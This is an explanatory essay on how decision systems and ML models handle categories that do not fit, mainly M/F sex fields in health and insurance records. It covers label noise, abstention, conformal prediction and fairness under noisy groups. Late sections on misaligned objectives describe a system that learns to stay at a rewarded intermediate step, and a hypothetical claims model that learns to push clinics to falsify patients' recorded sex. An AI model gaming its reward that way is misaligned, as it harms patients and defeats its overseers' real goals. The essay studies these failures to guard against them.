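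Adding "neither" as a third output does not solve the problem by itself. If no training record has that label, any probability the model gives it must be taken from M or F. This raises the loss, so training pushes that probability towards zero. Training examples of "neither" help only if later cases resemble them. In another of the experiments, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the examples of everything else were cups and skyscrapers. The model then recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither known class, but did badly on hamsters and mice. If an agency used non-binary patients as its training examples of "neither", the model might likewise do badly on a man whose M matches his identity but not his organs.

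### Random errors and missing values

Machine-learning researchers call wrong labels "noise" and distinguish two kinds. In closed-set noise, such as a recording error, the right label is on the list of available labels, while in open-set noise it may not be. *Label Noise* (2023) gives the example of a photograph of Tiger Woods labelled "tiger" in a collection of animal pictures, where "golfer" is not an option.

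If developers know how often each kind of recording error occurs, they can correct for it. Suppose the error rates for a sex field are:

| Right value | Recorded as M | Recorded as F |
|---|---|---|
| M | 80% | 20% |
| F | 10% | 90% |

A file of 1,000 patients records 240 as M and 760 as F. If m patients should be recorded as M, and the file records M for 80% of them and 10% of the rest, then 0.8m + 0.1(1,000 − m) = 240, so m is 200. This calculation doesn't require knowing which records are wrong.

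Patrini and colleagues build the same idea into the training loss. One of their methods adjusts the loss using the inverse of the table of error rates, and another applies the table to the model's predictions. They prove that, with either method, the model that minimises the expected loss on noisy labels is the one that would minimise it on clean labels. This requires that the table is invertible, that developers know it or estimate it well, and that the errors depend only on the right value, not on anything else about the patient.

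Now suppose neither M nor F is right for some of the patients, and that clerks enter M for 45% of them and F for the rest. All three of these populations produce the same file:

| M is right | F is right | Neither is right | Recorded as M | Recorded as F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 0 | 240 | 760 |
| 150 | 750 | 100 | 240 | 760 |
| 100 | 700 | 200 | 240 | 760 |

The error rates for the first two groups are exactly right in every row, but the correction always gives 200 and 800, with no one in the third group. Even someone who knew the 45% figure could not choose between the rows, because two totals cannot determine the sizes of three groups.

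In *Extended T*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020) add a row to the table of error rates for everything outside the list. To estimate this row, they use the other data to sort the training examples into one more cluster than there are listed classes. They assume that unlisted cases are a minority, so they treat the smallest cluster as the unlisted cases. This may work for photographs of faces, one of their examples. In health records, the smallest cluster could just be people with an unusual illness, and some of the people the list fails won't form a cluster at all.

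Recording errors may not be random enough for the simpler correction either. For example, when clinic staff change an M to an F to get a claim paid, the errors occur mainly in records of procedures that the insurer would otherwise deny. An average error rate for all patients would be much too low for those procedures.

### What a million claims would show

In this invented example, an insurer receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 1,000 trigger a sex conflict. Of these, 400 are valid and 600 contain a mistake. If the insurer denies all 1,000 and decides every other claim correctly, it is wrong on 0.04% of all claims but on 40% of those with a sex conflict. Under an objective that only counts errors, this policy would still score better than paying all 1,000, because it makes 400 errors instead of 600.

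The two errors do not do equal harm, so suppose the developers give them different costs. A wrongful denial costs $500, a wrongful payment costs $100, and a review costs $80 and always finds the right answer. The expected costs per flagged claim are:

- **Deny:** 0.4 × $500 = $200
- **Pay:** 0.6 × $100 = $60
- **Review:** $80

Paying is the best choice. Denying would be cheaper than paying only if fewer than one in six flagged claims were valid.

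However, the developers do not know that 400 claims are valid. Their data labels a denied claim as a mistake unless the clinic resubmits it and the insurer pays. Suppose this happens to 32.4% of the valid claims, the share of denied preventive claims that doctors resubmitted in Hoagland and colleagues' study. The data then labels about 130 claims as valid, or 13% of those flagged.

| Valid claims relabelled | Share that looks valid | Deny | Pay | Review |
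|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | $200 | $60 | $80 |
| 32.4% | 13% | $65 | $87 | $80 |
| None | 0% | $0 | $100 | $80 |

At 13%, denying looks cheapest, but its real cost is still $200 a claim. The 1,000 decisions therefore cost $200,000, whereas paying would have cost $60,000, and patients may bear much of this. A larger sample would only make the 13% figure more precise.

If nobody relabels any claims, the training objective assigns no cost to denying them. Raising the cost of a wrongful denial from $500 to $5,000 makes no difference, because no claims in the data are labeled as wrongful denials. A developer who cared a great deal about patients could choose a suitable loss and still train a model that denied every one of these claims.

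When only some positive cases have labels, developers can partly correct for this by dividing the share of all cases labelled positive by the proportion of positive cases that get a label (Bekker and Davis, *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, 2018). Here, 0.1296 / 0.324 gives the true figure of 40%. But developers need to know the 32.4%, which they cannot work out from the labels alone. A lack of labels can mean either that there are few positive cases or that few of them get labelled (*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, 2018). The same data could come from 130 valid claims that clinics always resubmitted.

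The correction also assumes that every valid claim has the same chance of being relabelled. Suppose the flagged claims come equally from two clinics, each with 200 valid claims out of 500. The first clinic has 60% of its valid claims relabelled, while the second has only 4.8% relabelled because it has fewer billing staff. The average is still 32.4%, but the corrected estimates are 74% valid at the first clinic and 6% at the second. The model would pay all the first clinic's flagged claims and deny all the second's, although 40% are valid at both.

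### When to send a claim to a person

Review is a form of abstention. Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, gives the best threshold for abstaining. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs 0.2, a system with two possible answers should choose one only if that answer's probability is above 80%, according to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). By the same reasoning, when errors have different costs, as in the claims example, the system should choose whichever of the three options has the lowest expected cost.

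At $80, review is the cheapest option only if between 16% and 20% of flagged claims are valid. If the insurer cuts the cost to $20, perhaps by having a clerk phone the clinic, the range widens to between 4% and 80%. At the true figure of 40%, review then costs $20 and paying costs $60. At 13%, review still costs $20 and denying appears to cost $65. At 0%, denying still appears to cost nothing, so the model denies the claim.

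Cheap review therefore makes bad labels less harmful, because the insurer makes the same decision whether its estimate is 13% or 40%. Review also produces better labels, since after reviewing the 1,000 claims the insurer would know that 400 were valid. But an insurer that starts from an estimate of 0% reviews nothing, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. It could get that evidence by reviewing a random sample of flagged claims, regardless of what the model recommends. Reviewing 50 of them would cost $1,000 and should find about 20 valid claims.

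Chow's rule is optimal only if the system has the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far from the true values. A missing category can cause such errors while the model still assigns a high probability to one of the categories it has.

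*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) distinguishes between abstaining because a case is ambiguous and abstaining because it is an outlier, unlike the cases in the training data. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity. If the insurer has denied hundreds of claims for men's pelvic examinations and labelled them all as mistakes, the next one is neither ambiguous nor an outlier, because the training data contains many like it, all with the same label.

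### Sets of possible answers

A model can also express doubt by giving several answers. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) studies models that output a set of plausible labels. The aim is to keep the sets as small as possible on average while including the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage, such as 90%. Abstaining is a special case in which the set contains every label on the list.

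A method called conformal prediction can guarantee the coverage without assuming that the model's probabilities are right. For the M/F model, it could work as follows:

1. The developers set aside 99 records that they did not use for training, known as calibration data.
2. For each record, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded value. A high score means that the model did badly.
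3. They sort the scores and take the 90th lowest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new patient, the set includes every value with a score of 0.7 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

A prediction of 88% M and 12% F gives a set containing only M, while 60% M and 40% F gives a set containing both. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling within the threshold, in which case the set contains the right value.

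But "right" here means the recorded value, because that is what the calibration data contains. If clerks enter F for a non-binary patient, a set containing F counts as a success.

The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so it can hide poor results for a small group. In one of Sadinle and colleagues' examples, 95% of cases belong to one class and 5% to another that partly overlaps with it. The sets can include the right label for almost everyone in the large class and still often miss it for the small one. Developers can instead require 90% coverage for each class separately, but this is difficult for rare classes. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) offers a compromise that guarantees the average of the classes' coverage rates, with each class on the list counting equally and any class missing from the list left out.

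### Classes absent from the calibration data

The sets can contain only labels the model was trained on, so they never cover someone whose right label is missing. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, calculate how this affects the overall guarantee. If half of new cases have labels that never appeared before, coverage can't exceed 50%, even if the developers set a target of 90%. If only one case in 1,000 has such a label, coverage is still at least 89.9%. The overall figure would look fine even though coverage for the people with the missing label was zero. With a fixed M/F field, even a larger drop would be invisible, because the test data would also list these people as M or F.

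A class can also be on the list but have no calibration examples. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) deleted all the calibration examples for 300 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Two methods that set a separate threshold for each class could not calculate one for any of the 300. Octadion and colleagues write that no procedure can guarantee coverage for an individual class without calibration examples. Their own method estimates a threshold from the model's internal weights, which raised coverage for the worst-covered class by about six percentage points on average. It works only because the model had already trained on labelled pictures of these classes. A value that was never on the list would have no such weights.

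They also found that with fewer than about 35 test examples per class, nobody could demonstrate an improvement in the worst-covered class, even using a method that was given the right answers. An agency with a dozen known cases of a misfit may therefore be unable to tell whether a new method has helped.

When no label fits, a model may still return one instead of an empty set. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) tested this on short-lived events in the sky, such as exploding stars. With a coverage target of 90%, 77.5% of the objects from outside the known classes got a set with a single label, which was necessarily wrong. With a target of 80%, which makes the sets smaller, 40% of these objects got an empty set. An M/F model with the threshold in the example can never return an empty set, because one of the two values always has a probability of at least 50%.

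Xie and colleagues restore the overall guarantee by adding a "joker", a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen. To decide when to include it, they use the number of labels that have appeared exactly once to estimate how likely the next label is to be new. This is an old idea from counting species. If many species appear only once in a sample, there are probably more to discover. In tests on photographs of celebrities, coverage stayed at the guaranteed 80% even when many of the people in the test pictures were new.

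The estimate depends on someone recording a new label when a new kind of case appears, as a naturalist does when naming a new species. A clerk filling in an M/F field has to choose M or F. In a million patient records, neither value will appear exactly once, so the formula, (labels seen once + 1) / (records + 1), gives a chance of about one in a million that a new label will appear. It would give the same answer if 10,000 of the patients fitted neither value.

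An agency that adds a value later must also avoid disrupting decisions about everyone else. *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) presents a method that keeps decisions for existing labels unchanged as the list grows. The method requires labelled examples of each new class, so the agency must already know that the value was missing and have identified some of the people it describes.

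## Objectives that treat a recorded category as evidence

When a category does not fit, the best remedy is usually to record the fact the decision needs and use that instead. If an agency has only the category, its software can treat the recorded value as evidence about that fact, allowing for the possibility that the value is misleading. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, mostly for robots and standard test datasets.

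### The fact a decision depends on

A designer can first ask what must be true of a person for a decision to be right, and then check whether the data field records it.

| Decision | What the system or study uses | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to invite for a smear | M or F on the GP's register | Whether the patient has a cervix |
| Whether to renew a child's Medicaid | A test of the whole household | The household's income against the child's own limit |
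| How much Universal Credit to pay | The date wages arrived | The month the wages were for |
| Whether recruiters reject more women's CVs | The applicant's gender identity | The gender a recruiter infers from the name |

The last row follows an argument in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026). A recruiter might take a woman called Alex for a man when reading her CV and for a woman when interviewing her. A study of CV screening and a study of interviews therefore need different facts about her.

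Someone has to ask for the right fact and keep it up to date, and a more detailed record reveals more about the patient. If no better fact is worth collecting, the agency can leave the field out of the decision, as Medicare did when it dropped its inpatient sex check. Deleting the field from the record is riskier. Dong and Wang point out that an American credit law originally restricted lenders' collection of demographic data to prevent deliberate discrimination. Without such data, discrimination is also harder to measure.

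Often the agency has only the category. A system that treats the recorded category c as a fact chooses the decision a with the smallest loss, L(a, c). One that treats it as evidence also uses the rest of the record, x, and chooses the decision with the smallest expected loss across all possible true situations z:

Σ P(z | c, x) × L(a, z)

The probability of each true situation given the record, P(z | c, x), is hard to estimate because past labels may repeat the category's mistakes. Four methods offer ways to estimate it or to act sensibly without it.

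### Combining several records of one person

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for working out a hidden fact from several fallible reports when nobody has the correct answers. It works roughly as follows:

1. Guess the truth about each person, for example by majority vote among the sources.
2. Compare each source's reports with the guesses to estimate how often it makes each kind of error.
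3. Use these error rates to improve the guesses, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The probability of z is then proportional to how common z is, multiplied by the probability that each source would report what it did if z were true. Suppose half of all patients have a cervix, and the error rates are:

| Report | Patients with a cervix | Patients without one |
|---|---|---|
| M on the GP's register | 1% | 97% |
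| A recent smear on file | 80% | 1% |

A patient recorded as male has about a 1% chance of having a cervix. If the record also shows a recent cervical smear, the chance rises to about 45%. The NHS should probably invite that patient for cervical screening, since an invitation costs little. OHDSI's check would flag the same record as implausible.

The multiplication assumes that errors in the sources are independent. If a hospital copied its M from the GP's register and the model counted both, the 45% would fall to under 1%, even though the copy added no information about the patient. Administrative systems routinely copy from one another, so this is a serious weakness.

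The basic method also assumes that every source uses the same list of labels. Camilleri and Williams (2020), in *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model*, relaxed this assumption for a study of caged mice. Eleven annotators had labelled 27.5 hours of behaviour using four different lists, some of which lacked labels that others had. They combined the lists into a full set of 13 labels and added a fixed table showing which label on each shorter list, if any, covers each of the 13. Behaviour that a list does not cover counts as "not in schema".

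The extended model predicted unseen annotations better than separate models for each list, raising the average log-likelihood from −3.40 to −2.39 (higher is better). Nobody knew what the mice were really doing, so Camilleri and Williams tested accuracy on simulated data. Accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 84.5% under realistic conditions, but from 35.7% to 69.3% when most annotations came from the less informative lists.

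A hospital could use the same approach to combine old M/F records with newer ones that allow X. But the annotators of the mouse data had instructions to leave a moment blank if no label fitted, and Camilleri and Williams treated a moment as "not in schema" only if every annotator responsible for it had left it blank. A clerk whose software rejects blanks has to enter M or F, so the records don't show when neither fitted. The method also needs someone to supply the full list of labels, so it can't identify a category missing from every list.

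A similar problem arises when a government changes its categories. In 2024 the United States replaced separate federal questions on race and ethnicity with a single question that includes a new Middle Eastern or North African category. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) examines what analysts can learn about the new groups from old data. Analysts often use fixed weights to convert between old and new categories, but the paper cites a warning that this can introduce consequential errors and calculates a range instead.

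Suppose 5% of people in an old category have a disease, and a tenth of everyone in that category would now choose a new one. The disease rate in the new group could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, because the group might include none of the cases or all of them. This range is too wide to help much in treating a patient, but a single estimate converted from the old rate would hide how little we can learn about the new group from the old data.

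### Planning for the worst plausible errors

Wrongly recorded categories also affect checks for discrimination. Developers may require a model to approve qualified people at similar rates in every group, but equal rates across the recorded groups can hide a gap between the true groups. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proves an upper limit on that gap.

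Suppose a lender approves 80% of all applicants, including 80 of the 100 people recorded in one group. Ten of those 100 people belong to other groups, and ten true members of the group are recorded elsewhere. In the worst case, the lender approved all ten nonmembers and refused all ten members recorded elsewhere, so it approved only 70 of the group's 100 true members. The group's true approval rate is then ten percentage points below the overall rate, a gap that is hidden in the recorded data and equals the share of true members recorded elsewhere.

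In general, if the model meets the requirement for the recorded group, it can miss the requirement for the true group by at most γ, an upper limit on the total variation distance between the two groups. That distance is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any event. If the groups are the same size, γ can be the share of the true group's members who are missing from the recorded group.

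Wang and colleagues then train models to meet the requirement even in the worst case. One method allows for every possible true group within distance γ of the recorded one. The other uses a smaller dataset with both recorded and true groups to give each person a probability of belonging to each true group, and allows for every set of probabilities consistent with that dataset.

They tested the methods on predicting who earned over $50,000 in 1994 US census data, with groups defined by race, and on predicting credit card defaults in Taiwan, with groups defined by education. Before adding any errors to the groups, they got these results:

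| | Income: wrong predictions | Income: largest gap | Credit: wrong predictions | Credit: largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 14.5% | 2.3 points over the limit | 18.0% | 2.6 points over |
| Requirement using true groups | 14.6% | 4.7 points under | 18.0% | 1 point under |

With correct groups, requiring fairness barely reduced accuracy. Wang and colleagues next moved between 10% and 50% of people to a random wrong group. Models trained to be fair to the recorded groups stayed accurate but became less fair to the true groups as more people were moved. Both robust methods met the fairness requirement on average at every error rate, but they made more wrong predictions, especially the method that used only γ. Too much caution could make a model useless, because it could meet the requirement perfectly by predicting that nobody earned over $50,000.

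These random errors are unlike those in a clinic that changes M to F mainly for procedures an insurer would otherwise deny. Wang and colleagues also assume that someone has already chosen the true groups. If those groups are only M and F, the guarantee does not cover non-binary people as a group. The method based on probabilities could include them, because it allows the list of true groups to be longer than the list of recorded ones. A hospital could survey 2,000 patients to estimate how often non-binary patients are recorded as M or F, but if 1% were non-binary, it would have only about 20 people to base the estimate on. Wang and colleagues left experiments with lists of different lengths to later research.

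Later researchers have extended the approach, including to systems that rank people. In *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025), Wu, Lin and colleagues prove a similar limit for AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They tested their method on standard datasets and on detecting faked faces, so its performance in a working agency is also unknown.

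### Doubting the stated objective

Developers can also treat the objective itself as evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers choose objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind. A stated objective then reveals what the designer wants in those situations, but little about others. The probability that the designer really wanted objective w is proportional to:

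P(w) × e^(βV) / Z

P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand. V measures how well the stated objective performs in the designer's test situations, judged by w. β reflects how good the designer is at choosing objectives, and Z prevents an objective from seeming likely just because it scores everything highly.

"Inverse Reward Design" describes a simulation in which a designer tells a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt to grass. The training map has no lava, but lava covers 5% of the test map. A robot that follows the stated objective literally may drive through it. With inverse reward design, the robot's software finds that objectives with and without a penalty for lava fit the training map equally well. It plans for the worst case among these objectives, so the robot avoids the lava.

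An insurer's sex check could work similarly. Suppose that every claim with a sex conflict in the developers' tests contained a typing error.

| Possible objective | Claim with a typing error | Valid claim from a man with a cervix |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every sex conflict | Reject | Reject |
| Reject only mistaken claims | Reject | Pay |

The tests cannot show which objective the developers wanted, because the two objectives differ only on claims the tests did not include. If a wrongful denial costs $500, a wrongful payment $100 and a review $80, review has the lowest worst-case cost. This holds even if every such claim in past data is labeled a mistake, because the worst case does not depend on how common valid claims appear.

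Each review costs $80, so the insurer can't apply this caution to every claim. If 1,000 claims in a million have a conflict involving recorded sex, reviewing only those would cost $80,000, while reviewing all million would cost $80 million. Inverse reward design limits caution to cases where plausible objectives disagree.

Delay is harder to deal with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that planning for the worst case requires a reference point. If that point is the current state, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. Someone already on Medicaid would likewise keep their coverage during a review, but a new applicant would have none until someone had read the file. Typical behaviour during training was a better reference point in the simulation, but for an insurer that might mean going back to denying claims. An agency should therefore choose the reference point by comparing the harms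 of delay and overpayment, and could give some new applicants provisional benefits.

The method did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass and target. It then had to infer what the designer wanted, and where to be uncertain, from behaviour planned on the sorted terrain instead of the raw sensor readings, which was harder. An M/F field sorts people in much the same way before the decision system receives their data. If a man with a cervix has never had related care, nothing in his record would make the system cautious. The method also works only if the objectives it considers include one close to the right one, and it can avoid good things, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold, as well as bad ones.

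Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer questions would be key to solving these problems. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) develop this idea. An insurer could ask its policy staff about a claim like the man's before the system processed one, as long as somebody thought to include it.

### What an objective leaves out

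*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses objectives that include only some of the things people care about. In the paper's model, everything people value competes for limited resources. The paper proves that if optimisation settles at a final state, everything the objective omits ends up at its minimum, because the system can always gain by moving resources to something the objective includes.

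Optimizing an objective that leaves things out is not always harmful overall, but the loss can grow without limit if the omitted things can get bad enough and the gains from the rest eventually stop making up for it. At an insurer, time that staff spend on unusual claims is time they can't spend on ordinary ones, so an objective that rewards only the number of claims processed would push the time spent on unusual claims towards zero.

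One remedy in the model is to keep whatever the objective omits at its current level. Another is to revise the objective regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revision brings steady improvement if the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of revision. If the system might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

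This is a good argument for introducing an automated check gradually and examining its effects before expanding it. But the proof assumes that people can see how everything they value is changing. An insurer that never learns about patients who have stopped seeking care would not know to revise the objective.

Even a small reward for an intermediate step can draw a system away from its real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that gets a large reward for reaching its goal and must then spend a long time getting back before it can reach the goal again. If the objective also gives a twentieth of that reward for each moment spent at an intermediate step, the system does best by staying at that step forever. For an insurer, records without conflicts are a step towards correct payment. A system rewarded even slightly for each conflict-free claim might learn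 to encourage clinics to change a patient's recorded sex from M to F.

### When no explanation fits

The methods above mostly weigh up possibilities that someone has already listed. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, ask whether any of the listed possibilities fits. They studied a robot arm that learns a person's preferences when the person pushes it. For each possible preference θ, they model the probability of a push as proportional to:

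e^(−β × cost of the push and the resulting movement under θ)

If β is high, people nearly always choose pushes that serve θ well. If β is zero, every push is equally likely, so the robot can't learn what the person wants from a push. Most earlier methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the pushes. If the most likely β is below a chosen threshold for every θ, the robot can stop and ask for help.

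They tested this with 12 people who corrected the way the robot carried a cup. In some tasks, people tried to keep the cup upright, but the software could only represent the cup's distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly changed that distance. Estimating β significantly reduced such errors but did not teach the robot to keep the cup upright. When the software could represent what people wanted, estimating β made no significant difference.

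An agency could use overrides and appeals in the same way. Suppose an insurer has two explanations for wrongful denials: ordinary typing errors, which lead staff to overturn 2% of denials, and faulty billing software at a clinic, which leads them to overturn 10%. One month, staff overturn 30 of 50 denials of pelvic examinations for patients recorded as M. Typing errors would account for about one of those reversals, and faulty software for about five. Since neither explanation fits, the insurer should stop denying these claims automatically and find out what the patients have in common.

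Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot working close to a person could ignore corrections it cannot explain and carry on with its task. An insurer that ignored such corrections would discard the best evidence that its categories are wrong.

The method failed when a wrong explanation fit the data. In one test, people tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal the software could not represent. Some of their movements also kept it away from a laptop, so the software inferred with high confidence that they wanted to protect the laptop. Similarly, if a clinic changes an M to an F to get a claim paid, a typing error would also explain the change, so the insurer's confidence in its categories would stay high.

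Overrides can be too rare to reveal a problem, as doctors resubmit only about a third of denied preventive claims. They can also be too common, because some clinics may add an override to claims with real mistakes if it always gets them paid. The insurer could check a random sample of overridden claims to see whether the category fits poorly or clinics are misusing the override. If most of the claims were valid, tightening the override would mainly penalize those who used it correctly.

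### Estimates for groups and labels for individuals

Few studies appear to apply these methods to administrative records. The closest work from 2025 and 2026 mainly concerns audits and statistics. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) uses four prediction tasks from a large US census survey. It argues that the way group labels go missing changes both the disparities an audit reports and the remedy it recommends.

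*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) is a company's evaluation of its own software for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance. Differences in error rates by sex, age and socioeconomic status were similar whether or not the analysis included patients with "Unknown" entries. Results for race varied more because excluding those patients left fewer records. This is useful evidence about the effect of missing entries, but it does not show whether patients' recorded sex was correct.

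Dong and Wang consider any guess by software at a person's gender illegitimate, even if it is correct, because it undermines the person's authority over their own gender. But they argue that such guesses can still produce valid statistical measurements of discrimination against women as a group. Similarly, a US regulator used estimates of borrowers' race in 2013 to detect disparities in car lending.

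Some researchers recommend estimating a narrow fact, such as the gender people infer from a name, and reporting results only for groups. They also recommend using the model's continuous scores instead of turning each score into a label. If 60% of people called Alex are men and 40% are women, labelling every Alex a man counts no women, while counting each as 0.6 of a man and 0.4 of a woman gives the right totals. This requires calibrated scores, meaning that 60% of the people who score 0.6 are men.

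Calibration is enough for counting people, but not always for measuring how an institution treats them. Suppose a lender receives applications from 1,000 men called John, 1,000 women called Mary, and 1,000 people called Alex, of whom 600 are men. It approves 80% of the Johns and 60% of the Marys. In one version of this example, the lender sees only names and approves 70% of the Alexes, regardless of gender. In the other, it knows each applicant's gender and approves 80% of the male Alexes and 60% of the female ones.

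| What the lender knows | True gap between men and women | Gap using scores | Gap using labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 13.4 points | 13.4 points | 15 points |
| Each applicant's gender | 20 points | 13.6 points | 16 points |

Scores give the correct gap when the lender relies only on names. When the lender knows more than it can infer from a name, scores understate the gap, and here they do worse than labels. This supports Dong and Wang's advice to estimate what the decision-maker perceives, but an auditor who follows it has to know what the lender could see.

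Pipal and colleagues cite a survey of 19,924 scholars in which the best tool for guessing gender from names was wrong for 43% of Chinese women. They also indicate that no validated method exists for estimating gender disparities from such guesses. Dong and Wang themselves accept that estimated gender cannot properly measure discrimination against transgender and non-binary people. They would use it only if there is no reasonable alternative, such as linking to records of self-reported gender.

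A population estimate could help the NHS decide whether to change its cervical screening rule. If a survey found that three in every 1,000 patients registered as male had a cervix, the NHS could work out how many more appointments it would need. But if a program gave every patient registered as male the same 0.3% chance of having a cervix, the NHS would still have to ask them to find out which ones to invite.
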